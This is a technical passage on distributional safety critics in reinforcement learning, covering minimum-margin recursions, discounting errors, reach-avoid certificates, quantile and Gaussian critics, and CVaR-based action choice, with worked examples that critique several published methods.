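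Let d be the largest distance between two candidate solutions at any state. From a state x, let both move to the same next state x′, and pair their outcomes there to make the average gap as small as possible, so that it is at most d. The recursion then maps each outcome z to (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{l(x), z}. This map is γ-Lipschitz, so it reduces a gap of g to at most γg, and the paired outcomes end up at most γd apart on average. The distance between the updated solutions is at most this average gap, so each update multiplies the largest distance by at most γ. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a contraction for sums of rewards with the same pairing technique.

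For bounded margins, the argument also works with the largest gap in place of the average one, so every quantile converges at this rate. If the first guess is at most 7 feet off, 128 exact updates bring all quantiles to within 0.01 feet of their limits at γ = 0.95. At γ = 0.9995, which Wang and colleagues used for their race car, the same accuracy takes about 13,100 updates.

### Reaching a target

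Many tasks require the system to reach a target as well as to avoid failure. Let t(x) be a target margin, zero or positive inside the target and negative outside. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, score a trajectory at each moment by the smaller of the target margin now and the smallest safety margin so far, and then take the best moment. They work in continuous time against a worst-case disturbance, but the score suits random disturbances equally well. In discrete time it obeys

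R(x) has the same distribution as min{ l(x), max{ t(x), R(x′) } }.

Suppose a robot's safety margins are 1, 0.5, 0.3 and −1, and its target margins are −2, −1, 0.2 and −0.5. Working backwards gives R = −1 at the last step and R = 0.2 at each earlier one. The robot reaches the target safely at the third step, so the later collision does not count. Over a finite horizon, the quantile of R at level α is non-negative exactly when the robot reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − α.

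The discounted form is (1 − γ) min{l, t} + γ min{l, max{t, R′}}. Taking the minimum or maximum with a fixed number never increases the difference between two values, so the same proof of contraction applies.

### When the policy changes too

The proof compares two candidates under the same policy. If the controller instead chooses its actions based on the candidate, a small difference between the candidates can change the action and therefore the whole distribution.

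Suppose the controller picks the action with the higher CVaR at α = 0.5. One action is a gamble that gives a margin of −1 with probability 0.25 and 1.2 otherwise, so its CVaR is 0.1. The other action gives a certain margin, which one candidate puts at 0.11 and a second candidate puts at 0.09. The two candidates are 0.02 apart, but the controller takes the sure action under the first and the gamble under the second. With γ = 0.9 and a present margin of at least 1.2, the resulting distributions one step earlier are 0.99 apart.

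*A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves for sums of rewards that the recursion with optimised actions is not a contraction in any metric between distributions, and that it sometimes has no solution. *A Cramér Distance perspective on Quantile Regression based Distributional Reinforcement Learning* recounts that the iterates still converge to the optimal policy's distribution if that policy is unique. That theorem covers actions chosen by their mean. Rao and colleagues face a similar problem with an ordinary critic, because the actions are chosen by a second value function that also counts task reward, and these choices can change abruptly. They update the safety values on a faster schedule so that the policy barely changes while the critic evaluates it.

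Yu and colleagues define a shield policy that picks, in every state, the action with the best quantile at the fixed level, assuming it will choose the same way in later states. They compute it by alternately updating the policy and its margin distribution, but do not prove that this procedure converges. They state that no other policy has a better quantile.

That is false in general. Suppose the controller in the first row of the table above has a second action at A that guarantees a margin of 0.5. At α = 0.10 the shield takes this action, because the original action, a gamble, has a quantile of −1 at A. From the start, however, the shield's quantile is 0.5, while the gamble's is 2 because its total probability of failure is only 0.075, which is below α. The counterexample holds under any discount, because the discounted map never reverses the order of outcomes.

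The shield can also allow too much risk. Suppose B fails with probability 0.15, and A offers a choice between a certain margin of 1 and a gamble that gives a margin of 2 but fails with probability 0.09. The shield selects the gamble, and the total failure probability is 0.12, above the limit. The certain option would have kept it at 0.075.

### A positive value for a certain failure

Yu and colleagues give their quantile the usual interpretation that if it is on the safe side at level α, the trajectory stays safe with probability at least 1 − α. This is correct for the minimum margin M but can fail completely for the discounted Z.

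Let the margin be 1 now and −0.1 ever after, with γ = 0.9. From the next step on, the discounted value is −0.1. Now it is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × min{1, −0.1} = 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01.

The system is deterministic, so every quantile of Z and the CVaR at every level equal 0.01. All the tests pass, even though failure is certain at the next step.

Interpreting γ as a continuation probability explains the number. With probability 0.1 the episode ends now with a minimum margin of 1, and with probability 0.9 it continues and the minimum is −0.1, so the mean is 0.01. The discount reintroduces the averaging of good and bad outcomes that the distribution was meant to avoid.

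On any trajectory, the discounted value Z is at least as high as the true minimum margin M, so any error overstates safety. If a quantile of Z is negative, the same quantile of M is negative too, but a positive quantile of Z doesn't establish the sign of M's quantile without further assumptions.

A discount factor closer to 1 only postpones the problem. If the margin is 1 for T steps and −0.1 from then on, the discounted value is 1 − 1.1γ^T. Even at γ = 0.9995, this value is positive when the failure is 191 or more steps away. Rao and colleagues interpret the sign of their discounted value as an indicator of safety only in the limit as γ approaches 1.

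Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, object that this ties accuracy to stability, because γ must be near 1 for accuracy and below 1 for stability. Their method learns a single value for each state and uses two parameters, λ and δ. It follows the trajectory for a random number of steps n, which averages 1/(1 − λ), and takes the smallest margin along the way. With probability δ^n, it also includes the critic's estimate for the rest of the trajectory in that minimum. If n is always 1, this is the discounted equation with γ = δ. With λ = 0.99 and δ = 0.9, the value in the example above is −0.0989, which has the right sign. But if the same failure is fifty steps away, the value is positive again.

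A designer can also keep Yu and colleagues' recursion and raise the required level. If no margin exceeds b, then Z ≥ b(1 − γ^T) rules out a failure in the first T steps. Requiring the quantile of Z to meet this bound restores the guarantee over that horizon. With b = 1 and γ = 0.9995, the required level is 0.09 for 190 steps and 0.63 for 2,000. The drawback is that a system whose margin always stays at 0.5 fails the 2,000-step test.

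### A discount that keeps the sign

Another form applies the discount only to the future value:

Z(x) has the same distribution as min{ l(x), γ Z(x′) }.

Along a trajectory, this recursion gives the smallest value of γ^k l(x_k). Multiplying a margin by γ^k does not change its sign, so Z is negative exactly when the trajectory fails. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) describes an early version of the recursion, valued because the iteration could converge from any starting function. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* proves the sign property and the contraction for continuous-time systems without disturbances. With disturbances, Z still has the right sign on every trajectory, the map is still γ-Lipschitz, and the quantile of Z at level α is non-negative exactly when the probability of ever failing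 is at most α.

The next table compares the two forms at γ = 0.9.

| Margins along the trajectory | True minimum | (1 − γ) l + γ min{l, Z′} | min{l, γZ′} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for ever | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 now, then −0.1 for ever | −0.1 | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| 1 for 50 steps, then −0.1 for ever | −0.1 | 0.994 | −0.0005 |

Yu and colleagues define their certificate, for a deterministic system, as the worst discounted margin, which is the quantity in the last column. But the equation they give for it, and its distributional version, compute the quantity in the second-to-last column.

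The values in the last column have the correct sign, but a late failure shrinks towards zero, and a trajectory that stays safe for ever has a value of exactly zero, however wide its margin. The first and third rows differ by only 0.0005, so a critic that is too high by 0.001 accepts the certain failure, and one that is too low by any amount rejects a perfectly safe state. The choice between < and ≤ also matters. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* gives two definitions of the states that can reach a set, one with V ≤ 0 and one with V < 0. Only the strict version works over an infinite horizon, because the states that never reach the set have V = 0.

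Discounting distorts the CVaR more than the quantile. Safe trajectories contribute zero, so, as with clipped margins, a required level of zero admits only policies that never fail. If the required level is negative, whether a policy meets it depends on both how deep its failures are and how late they occur. At γ = 0.95, an overflow of 3 feet after 100 steps counts as 0.018 feet, less than the 0.095 feet counted for an overflow of 0.1 feet at the next step.

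Over a finite horizon, safe trajectories keep a positive value, though it may be tiny. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) use this form to monitor a robot arm that grasps objects, and take a non-negative value as a sign that the task will succeed. Early in a long task, that value is small even if nothing is wrong, because the end is far off. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) points out that a bounded horizon needs no discount, and keeps one only as an option that favours reaching the goal early.

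The recursion can also discount the probability of a failure and leave its depth unchanged. It then samples whether the episode ends instead of averaging over the two outcomes, returning l(x) with probability 1 − γ and min{l(x), Z′} otherwise. This too shrinks the average gap by the factor γ. In the example, it gives 1 with probability 0.1 and −0.1 with probability 0.9, so the quantile is negative at every α below 0.9. The recursion yields the exact distribution of the minimum margin over an episode of random length. A failure after T steps keeps its full depth but counts with probability γ^T, which understates the danger over a longer period.

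### Certificates for the probability of success

For a target, the same shrinkage is on the safe side, because it lowers the probability of success. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, build on this. Their controller must reach a target without entering an unsafe set, with probability at least p and at the lowest cost. In terms of margins, l is c in allowed states and −c in unsafe ones, and t is c in the target and negative elsewhere. Their recursion is

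W(x) = min{ l(x), max{ t(x), γ E[W(x′)] } }.

They prove that it is a contraction and that the probability of reaching the target safely is at least W(x)/c wherever W(x) is positive. They call this lower bound a reach-avoid probability certificate.

With these margins, an expectation inside a minimum no longer overstates safety. W equals c in the target and −c in the unsafe set. In any other state where W is positive, the recursion reduces to W(x) = γ E[W(x′)]. So W/c is at most the average of γ^T, where T is the number of steps to the target and failed trajectories count as zero. That average is at most the probability of success.

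The bound weakens quickly with distance. If success is certain but takes 50 steps, the certificate at γ = 0.95 is only 0.077. At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.5, a target more than 68 steps away fails the test even if the controller always reaches it. Pan and colleagues therefore divide by a compensation factor φ(x), the average of γ^T over successful trajectories only. In the 50-step example φ is also 0.077, so the corrected estimate is 1.

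They describe the corrected estimate as an optimisation target, not a certified bound. With exact values, it would be a certified lower bound on the probability of success, because W/c is at most φ times that probability. But one network learns W and another learns φ from successful rollouts, and if the learned φ is too low, the estimate can exceed the true probability.

The correction also leaves some slack. Suppose the next step leads to the target with probability 0.75 and to the unsafe set otherwise. Then W/c = γ(0.75 − 0.25) = 0.5γ and φ = γ, so the corrected estimate is 0.5, although the probability of reaching the target is 0.75. The estimate is lower because failures enter W as −c and φ does not account for them.

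An older equation uses indicators, with value 1 at the target and 0 for failure. It avoids this slack, and dividing its solution by φ gives the exact probability, but it gives a learner no signal until a trajectory reaches the target. Pan and colleagues' target margin can vary outside the target, so it can guide the search. They compared the two versions in simulation, using the compensation factor and the same number of training iterations for both.

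| Task | Reach rate with indicators | Reach rate with margins |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (noisy actions) | 44% | 80% |
| Hopper (noisy actions) | 32% | 94% |
| PointGoal | 45% | 78% |
| FixedWing | 47% | 88% |

For the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, thresholds p from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high reach rates and moderate cost. Thresholds of 0.8 or higher raised the cost sharply with little gain in reach rate.

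*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts safe arrival in a similar way and proves that, for a fixed policy, the discounted value is positive exactly where the probability of success is positive. This identifies the states from which success is possible but does not give its probability. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) learns the probability itself. Under a standard assumption, the known probabilities at the boundary determine the solution uniquely. Some assumption is necessary because, in a region where the system can remain forever without reaching the target or failing, any constant probability solves the undiscounted recursion.

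## Training quantile and Gaussian safety critics

A critic can learn the margin distribution from sampled transitions. A quantile critic represents it as a list of quantiles, and a Gaussian critic as a mean and a standard deviation. Both forms work for the minimum margin, but many published safety critics apply them to a trajectory's total cost or reward, which can rank trajectories differently than the minimum margin does.

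### One update of a quantile critic

For a state x and an action u, the critic outputs N numbers θ_1, …, θ_N. Each θ_i estimates the margin quantile at level τ_i = (i − 0.5)/N, the midpoint of the i-th of N equal probability intervals. One update has four steps.

1. The algorithm draws a transition (x, u, x′) from its stored experience, and the current policy picks an action u′ at x′.
2. A slowly changing copy of the critic, called the target network, supplies the N quantiles θ′_j at (x′, u′).
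3. The algorithm forms the targets y_j = min{l(x), θ′_j}, or their discounted version.
4. It adjusts the network to reduce the quantile regression loss, which averages the quantile penalty from the first section, with τ_i as its level, over all pairs of an output θ_i and a target y_j.

If each output θ_i can move independently, a gradient descent step of size η on the loss changes it by η(τ_i − F_i), where F_i is the fraction of targets below θ_i. An output at level τ_i = 0.1 therefore falls if more than a tenth of the targets are below it and rises if fewer are.

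Suppose the pond is 1 foot below its rim, the critic has five outputs, and η = 0.5.

| Level τ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile at the next state | −1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Target | −1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Present output | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Fraction of targets below it | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| New output | −0.55 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 1.15 |

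Taking the minimum with the present margin of 1 lowers the two highest next-state quantiles to 1. For α = 0.2, the CVaR estimate is the lowest of the five outputs, so this update lowers it from −0.5 to −0.55, and further updates with the same targets would take it to −1. For α = 0.4, the estimate is the average of the lowest two outputs.

Each transition includes only one possible next state, but over many transitions F_i averages to the probability that a target falls below θ_i under the mixture of all next states. The outputs therefore settle at the quantiles of that mixture.

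The size of the step doesn't depend on how far away a target is, so a target of −10 would push the lowest output down no faster than the target of −1 does. This protects the critic from outliers, but it also makes the critic slow to learn the depth of a rare, severe failure.

Many implementations smooth the loss by squaring errors smaller than a constant κ, which gives the quantile Huber loss. Enwerem and colleagues use it with κ = 1. Smoothing is harmless if typical errors are much larger than κ, but safety margins are often small enough for it to bias the estimate. Suppose the margin is 0.5 with probability 0.8 and −0.1 with probability 0.2, so its quantile at α = 0.10 is −0.1. No error exceeds 0.6, so with κ = 1 the loss is an asymmetric squared error, and the output at level 0.10 settles at +0.08. This positive value marks the system as safe, although it fails twice as often as α allows.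 The constant κ should be small compared with the margins near the boundary.

### A Gaussian critic inside a learned model

Distributional Reachability Policy Optimization (DRPO), by Yu and colleagues, is an early method that trains a critic to estimate the distribution of the minimum margin. It trains five neural networks, each of which predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next state. The networks start from different random weights and train on different batches of data. DRPO then simulates ten-step trajectories from states the robot has actually visited, picking one of the networks at random for each step. Simulated transitions make up 90 per cent of the training data for the critic and the policies.

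The Gaussian critic outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the discounted minimum margin. It is trained to maximise the likelihood of sampled targets. Its quantile is μ − kσ, where k = 1, 2 and 3 correspond to confidence levels β of 0.841, 0.977 and 0.999.

Two policies use this quantile. The shield policy maximises it and ignores the task. The main policy maximises reward minus a penalty that applies when the quantile is negative. Another network learns the penalty's weight for each state. During training, the robot executes the shield's action whenever the main policy proposes an action with a negative quantile.

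When Yu and colleagues evaluate the policy, they replace this switch with a line search that tries ten equal steps between the shield's action and the main policy's. They describe the search as picking the passing action nearest to the main policy's, which requires the largest passing weight on the main policy's action. The printed formula instead selects the smallest, which would return the shield's own action whenever that action passes.

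They tested DRPO on four simulated tasks:

- A cart earns reward for moving away from the centre of its track, but has to stop before a limit and keep a pole within 0.2 radians of upright.
- A quadrotor tracks a circle that conflicts with its height limits.
- A point robot drives to goals among five hazards, which it senses by lidar.
- A car does the same, with more complex dynamics.

The seven baselines included methods that limit the expected cost, a critic that deliberately overestimates the failure probability, a critic of the expected reachability value, and two methods with learned models.

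Over five random seeds, DRPO had the fewest cumulative violations during training on all four tasks, and its final policies almost never violated the constraints. Its reward was sometimes slightly lower. Yu and colleagues plot the violations as curves without listing totals. The two other model-based methods also had fewer violations than the rest, so part of the advantage comes from the learned model.

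Yu and colleagues tested the effect of each component by removing the critic's distribution and the shield in turn on the quadrotor and car tasks. Each component reduced training violations on its own, and the two together reduced them most. Without the shield, the policy still sometimes violated constraints during evaluation. Yu and colleagues attribute these violations to the cap on the penalty weight, because even the largest permitted weight gives almost no penalty when the quantile is only slightly negative.

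They also varied k from −1 to 3 on the car task, with the shield switched off. Violations fell as k rose, while the reward hardly changed. They attribute this to the networks' predictions becoming more similar during training, which shrinks σ and makes the choice of k matter less. They concluded that k = 2 was enough. But in the main comparison they used k = 1 for the two lidar tasks, which nominally allows 16 per cent of trajectories to fail. The final policies failed far less often, so β controlled how cautious the policies were but did not give their actual failure rate.

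### Safe with probability β

Yu and colleagues claim that a quantile on the safe side means safety with probability at least β. The earlier example of certain failure showed that the discount can make this claim false, and the claim would be doubtful even without a discount.

The probability refers to trajectories that the learned model generates, so if all five networks fail to model a patch of ice, their simulated cars cross it safely and every quantile of the safety margin looks safe.

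The spread of the model's predictions also mixes model error with real randomness. Suppose the real system is deterministic, and four of the model's five networks predict that a manoeuvre is safe while the fifth predicts a crash. The model may then assign a failure probability of about 0.2, although the real manoeuvre either always works or always fails. More data can resolve this disagreement, but it cannot remove real randomness such as gusts of wind. An engineer who reads β as a success rate over repeated trials needs to account only for real randomness, while one who wants protection against a poor model needs to account for both.

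Picking a new network at every step can make the spread too small. If the networks disagree about a steady sideways drift, using the same network throughout repeats its error at every step, so the spread grows a hundredfold over 100 steps. Switching networks at random partly cancels these errors, so the spread grows only tenfold.

The test also evaluates the wrong policy. DRPO accepts the main policy's action if the shield, taking over right after it, would keep the system safe with probability β. But the main policy acts again at the next step, and the test starts over. Suppose each of its actions has a 2 per cent chance of immediate failure, and the shield would otherwise keep the system safe. Every action passes an exact test at β = 0.977, yet a run of 100 such actions fails with probability 0.87.

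Finally, the critic's distribution needs the right shape. Suppose the minimum margin is +1 with probability 0.99 and −1 with probability 0.01. A Gaussian critic trained by maximum likelihood fits the mean, 0.98, and the standard deviation, 0.199. Three standard deviations below the mean is 0.38, so the fitted Gaussian implies that the margin exceeds 0.38 with probability 0.999, even though one trajectory in a hundred fails.

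The next table shows how high the probability of failure can be when the test μ − kσ ≥ 0 is passed. The last column follows from Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of falling at least k standard deviations below the mean by 1/(1 + k²) for any distribution with finite variance.

| Deviations k | Failure probability if Gaussian | Most accepted when margins are ±1 | Limit for any shape |
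|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 14.6% | 50% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 5.3% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.6% | 10% |

For margins of ±1, raising the requirement from one standard deviation to three reduces the nominal failure probability by a factor of more than 100, but reduces the failure probability actually accepted by a factor of less than 6. Minimum margins often have a similarly shaped distribution. Every trajectory that never gets closer to danger than its starting state x has M = l(x), so outcomes cluster at this maximum and the rest form a tail below it.

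The Gaussian critic can also be too conservative. If the margin is 0.1 with probability 0.99 and 10 otherwise, the system never fails, but the critic's estimate at three standard deviations below the mean is about −2.8, which indicates failure.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a Gaussian may be a coarse approximation. They add that the quantile will cover the true value with high probability if the critic's mean is close to that value. This argument suits a deterministic system, which has one true value to cover, but it doesn't help when the real margins vary from run to run.

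A quantile critic makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it needs enough outputs to capture rare outcomes. In the example of +1 and −1, the lowest of 100 exact outputs is at level 0.005 and equals −1. With 25 outputs, the lowest is at level 0.02 and equals +1, so the critic misses the −1 outcome.

### Critics of cumulative cost

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, also trained a Gaussian critic, but theirs learns the mean and variance of a discounted sum of costs. Their simulated robot incurs a cost of 1 for every time step it spends in a hazardous area. If the sum is Gaussian, its CVaR at α = 0.10 is 1.755 standard deviations above its mean. The algorithm raises a safety penalty while the computed CVaR exceeds a limit, here 15.

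The baselines are SAC, a standard algorithm without a safety constraint, and SAC-Lagrangian and CPO, which both limit the expected cost. The table gives averages over 300 test runs on a course with fixed hazards.

| Method | Mean cost | Mean cost in the worst tenth of runs | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 16.3 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
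| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian kept its mean cost within the limit, but the worst tenth of its runs accounted for almost all of that cost and did far worse than SAC's worst tenth. Only WCSAC at α = 0.1 kept the cost of the worst tenth below 15, and it had the lowest return in the table.

The policy met the limit despite the Gaussian assumption. Almost all of its cost came from the worst tenth of runs. If those thirty runs had all cost the same, a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation would have put the CVaR at 9.0 instead of 14.3, so a policy well over the limit could have passed under the Gaussian estimate.

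A CVaR limit of 15 does little to bound the probability of failure, because a robot may spend a dozen steps in the hazard on every run and still comply. Without discounting, meeting a limit below 1 would ensure that fewer than a fraction α of runs fail, because every failing run has a total cost of at least 1. Neither limit accounts for how deep the robot goes into the hazard.

A sum of costs can even make a crash look safer than a near miss. The VIA method in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* assigns a cost of 1 to each step the robot spends within 0.5 metres of an obstacle. Coming closer than 0.4 metres counts as a collision and ends the run. A robot that drives straight into an obstacle may spend only three steps within 0.5 metres of it, for a total cost of 3. A robot that moves slowly past at 0.45 metres for twelve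 steps and reaches its goal has a total cost of 12, which is above VIA's limit of 10. The minimum margin, which is the smallest distance to an obstacle minus 0.4 metres, is negative for the crash and 0.05 metres for the near miss.

VIA limits the CVaR of this total cost. Its critic builds each quantile by adding a positive amount to the one before, so the quantiles cannot cross. The critic also takes the remaining cost budget as an input, which serves the same purpose for a total cost as the running minimum does for a safety margin. In a simulated arena with eight obstacles, VIA reached its goal in 98.3 per cent of runs and collided in 1.7 per cent, compared with 12 per cent collisions for the WCSAC approach adapted to the same base algorithm.

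The Gaussian assumption alone does not explain this gap. CVaR-CPO, an older quantile method that VIA builds on, collided in 24 per cent of runs after the same kind of adaptation, while RCPO, which limits only the mean cost, collided in 4 per cent. RCPO had a lower average cost than VIA, 1.17 against 1.52, despite colliding more often. VIA's collision rate depended on the tail level, falling from 12 per cent at α = 0.9 to 10 per cent at α = 0.5 and 1.7 per cent at α = 0.1. On a physical robot, the collision rate was 8 per cent over 500 trials.

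The "reachability" in the paper's title refers to a check run after training. A verification program bounds the actions the policy could output given a small error in the observation, and the researchers test nine of these actions for a collision within one control interval. Even along runs that ended in a collision, 94.4 per cent of states passed. The overall pass rate was 99.1 per cent in simulation and 99.2 per cent on the physical robot, although the robot collided several times as often as in simulation. The check measures how steady a single action is and is a poor predictor of the minimum margin over a run.

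In their navigation experiment, Enwerem and colleagues train a critic to learn quantiles of the cost-to-go, which measures progress towards the goal. They apply the CVaR to a separate distribution, the one-step violation costs in a batch of stored experience, pooled over many states and times. Their robot reached 448 goals in 100 test episodes, compared with 239 for the plain quantile method and 329 for a version that penalised the mean violation cost. The average violation cost was between 0.05 and 0.06 for all three methods, so theirs improved task success much more than safety.

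Even that gain is hard to attribute to the tail term. As printed, the term contains only stored costs and not the network's outputs, so its gradient with respect to the network's weights is zero. The results for β = 0.90 and β = 0.95 are also identical in every column of the comparison.

### A quantile critic of the worst margin

*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* applies quantile regression directly to the minimum margin. It first trains a safety policy in simulation, then trains a second policy to reach goals with the safety policy as a backup. The safety policy has two groups of quantile critics. One learns the discounted minimum margin, using targets of the kind described above. The other learns the discounted reward for being near a balanced state, which the method converts into the number of steps needed to reach that state.

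The safety policy trains on the averages of all the quantiles. The robot uses the tail, the worst tenth of the outputs, only to decide which policy should act. It switches to the safety policy if those outputs predict that recovery would take too long or that the margin would come within 0.1 of failure.

The experiments covered a cart with a pole and a simulated drone, both of which fail under random actions.

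| | Cart and pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 12 | 9 |
| Steps per run | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Most mistakes in any run | 27 | 7 |

Some runs had no mistakes. On the cart, the added safety lowered the success rate to about 70 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for a standard method that ignored safety.

These results don't validate the margin critic by itself, since preliminary results were "catastrophic" when the switch relied on it alone. The discount probably contributed, because it can make a distant failure look safe, while the recovery time gives an earlier warning. On the cart, using the margin critic both to train the safety policy and in the switch gave the fewest mistakes. On the drone, using it only in the switch gave the fewest, at most 7 compared with 10 when it was also used in training.

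Most of the variation between runs came from the safety policy. One pretrained policy for the cart led to no mistakes in three runs, while another led to more than 25 in its worst run. Every mistake on the cart happened after the switch had handed over control, so the critics had detected the danger, but too late. In a typical failure, the recovery-time critics' predictions differed widely just before the mistake. The switch loses this warning sign by averaging the predictions, and the paper proposes using the disagreement in future versions.

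### Choosing the action with the best tail

When a critic provides a distribution for every action, the obvious rule is to pick the action with the highest CVaR. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe this as a common approach in robotics in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*. Their own distribution is over the discounted return, so its lower tail can reflect a slow journey as well as a collision.

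Lim and Malik (2022) proved in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* that using this rule inside the recursion can produce a policy that is optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR. Their counterexamples also apply to margins. Suppose α = 0.2 and a system makes two independent draws, each bad with probability 0.3. The minimum margin is −0.2 if both draws are bad and 1 otherwise. The controller can instead choose a guaranteed margin of 0.1. In one version it must choose before the first draw, and in the other it chooses only after a bad first draw.

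| When the controller chooses | Greedy rule | Best static CVaR | Best nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first draw | gamble | gamble | sure option |
| After a bad first draw | sure option | gamble | sure option |

Before the first draw, the gamble fails with probability 0.09. Its CVaR is (0.09 × −0.2 + 0.11 × 1)/0.2 = 0.46, so the greedy rule selects it over the sure option's 0.1. The nested calculation takes the CVaR after each draw, which gives the gamble a value of −0.2, so it selects the sure option.

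After a bad first draw, the gamble fails with probability 0.3 and has a CVaR of −0.2, so the greedy rule takes the sure option. Measured from the start, however, this plan has a CVaR of only 0.1, while the plan that gambles has 0.46. The results differ because the rule applies the full tail level again after the bad draw, as though the trajectory began there. A controller that has to handle both the CVaR from the start and the CVaR reapplied after the draw therefore follows neither consistently.

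The best static policy here needs no memory, so missing state variables do not fully explain the failure. The rule can also be too lenient. The shield of Yu and colleagues makes the same kind of choice with a quantile, and in one of the earlier examples it exceeded the permitted failure probability. Methods with continuous actions have the same problem if they train the policy to improve the critic's CVaR at every visited state, as Yang and colleagues do.

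Zhang and colleagues instead vary the weights on the quantiles early in training and gradually make them equal, so the final critic describes a policy that maximises the mean return. In use, the vehicle picks the action that does best under the least favourable weights in a permitted set. This avoids the unstable recursion, but the critic still evaluates each action as if the vehicle will maximise the mean return from the next step on, when it will actually continue to act cautiously.

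### Repairs

Lim and Malik keep one learned distribution for each state and action but change how the controller chooses actions. At the start, the controller sets a threshold s to the quantile of the best first action. Afterwards it picks the action with the smallest expected shortfall below s. The threshold changes as rewards arrive if the objective is a sum of rewards, but stays fixed if it is a minimum margin. For a minimum margin, an action's expected shortfall is the average of max(s − min{z, θ_i}, 0) over i, where z is the running minimum.

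In the example, s = 1. After a bad first draw, the expected shortfall is 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36 for the gamble and 0.9 for the sure option, so the controller now gambles, as the best static policy does.

Lim and Malik prove that this rule executes the best static policy if that policy is unique and depends only on the state, and if the critic has learned its distributions. They do not prove that training converges to those distributions.

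Their experiments suggest that the repair often helps. In a task with three successive choices between a steady and a variable reward, the best fixed policy takes the steady reward only when α is below about 0.62. At the last choice, the greedy rule takes the steady reward whenever α is below 0.83, because it ignores the rewards already collected. The repaired rule had a better CVaR at every α tested. It also did better in a stock-option task with real prices from 2016 to 2019, especially at small α. In the video game Asterix, with α = 0.25, the greedy rule did worse than a risk-neutral agent even on CVaR, and the repaired rule did better than both overall.

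*Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) criticises the lack of a convergence proof and points out that the threshold comes from an imperfect learned distribution. It proposes another algorithm that has a convergence result and also covers risk measures other than CVaR. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) objects that Lim and Malik cover only the special case in which the best policy needs no memory. Its method extends to spectral risk measures, which average all the quantiles with more weight on the worse ones.

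In the cloudburst example, the best policy needs memory. The margin distribution from a given level and action can then also depend on z, and a single stored distribution per state and action cannot represent both a pond that has already overflowed and one that has not. The general fix is to give the critic and the policy z and s as extra inputs, as in exact planning.

Another method skips the recursion for actions and adjusts the policy's parameters directly in the direction that raises the static CVaR. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) does this for the discounted cost of a trajectory, using a learned distribution to estimate the gradient. This optimizes the intended objective, but the policy still needs the right inputs. Muni and colleagues note that most gradient methods search only among policies that depend on the current state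 alone.

A designer who wants nested risk can instead replace the N next-state quantiles in the update with a single number, the CVaR of the best action at the next state. Every target is then the minimum of l(x) and that number. The critic's outputs describe how the next state's value varies, and averaging the lowest ones applies a one-step CVaR again. In the example, this critic selects the sure option in both versions, but it has the weaker guarantee for nested risk.

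## Errors of learned tails when failures are rare

A critic can converge to a distribution far from the true distribution of the minimum margin, and the error tends to be largest in the lower tail.

### Failures below the lowest quantile

The lowest of N evenly spaced quantiles lies at level 1/(2N), which is 1.6 per cent for 32 quantiles and 0.25 per cent for 200. If the failure probability from a state is below that level, all N quantiles are safe outcomes, even if the critic has learned them exactly.

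A critic can miss a large probability of failure by dropping a small one at every step. Suppose a robot takes 100 steps, each with an independent 0.5 per cent chance of failure, and its minimum margin is −1 if it fails and 1 otherwise. It fails in 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39 per cent, of trajectories. A critic with 32 outputs works backwards from the end. With one step to go, the failure probability is 0.005, which is below the lowest level, so all 32 outputs are 1. With two steps to go, the critic mixes a 0.5 per cent chance of −1 with a 99.5 per cent chance of a state whose stored outputs are all 1, so it drops the failure again. After 100 such backups, all 32 outputs are still 1.

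Adding outputs reduces the error, but not smoothly. With N outputs, each backup in effect rounds the failure probability to the nearest multiple of 1/N, and the next backup starts from the rounded value.

| Number of quantiles | 32 | 150 | 200 | 400 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported failure probability | 0% | 33% | 50% | 37.5% | 39% |

With 200 outputs, the critic almost always rounds up and overstates the danger. Only errors that understate the danger are unsafe, but a designer can't tell from the outputs which kind of error the critic is making.

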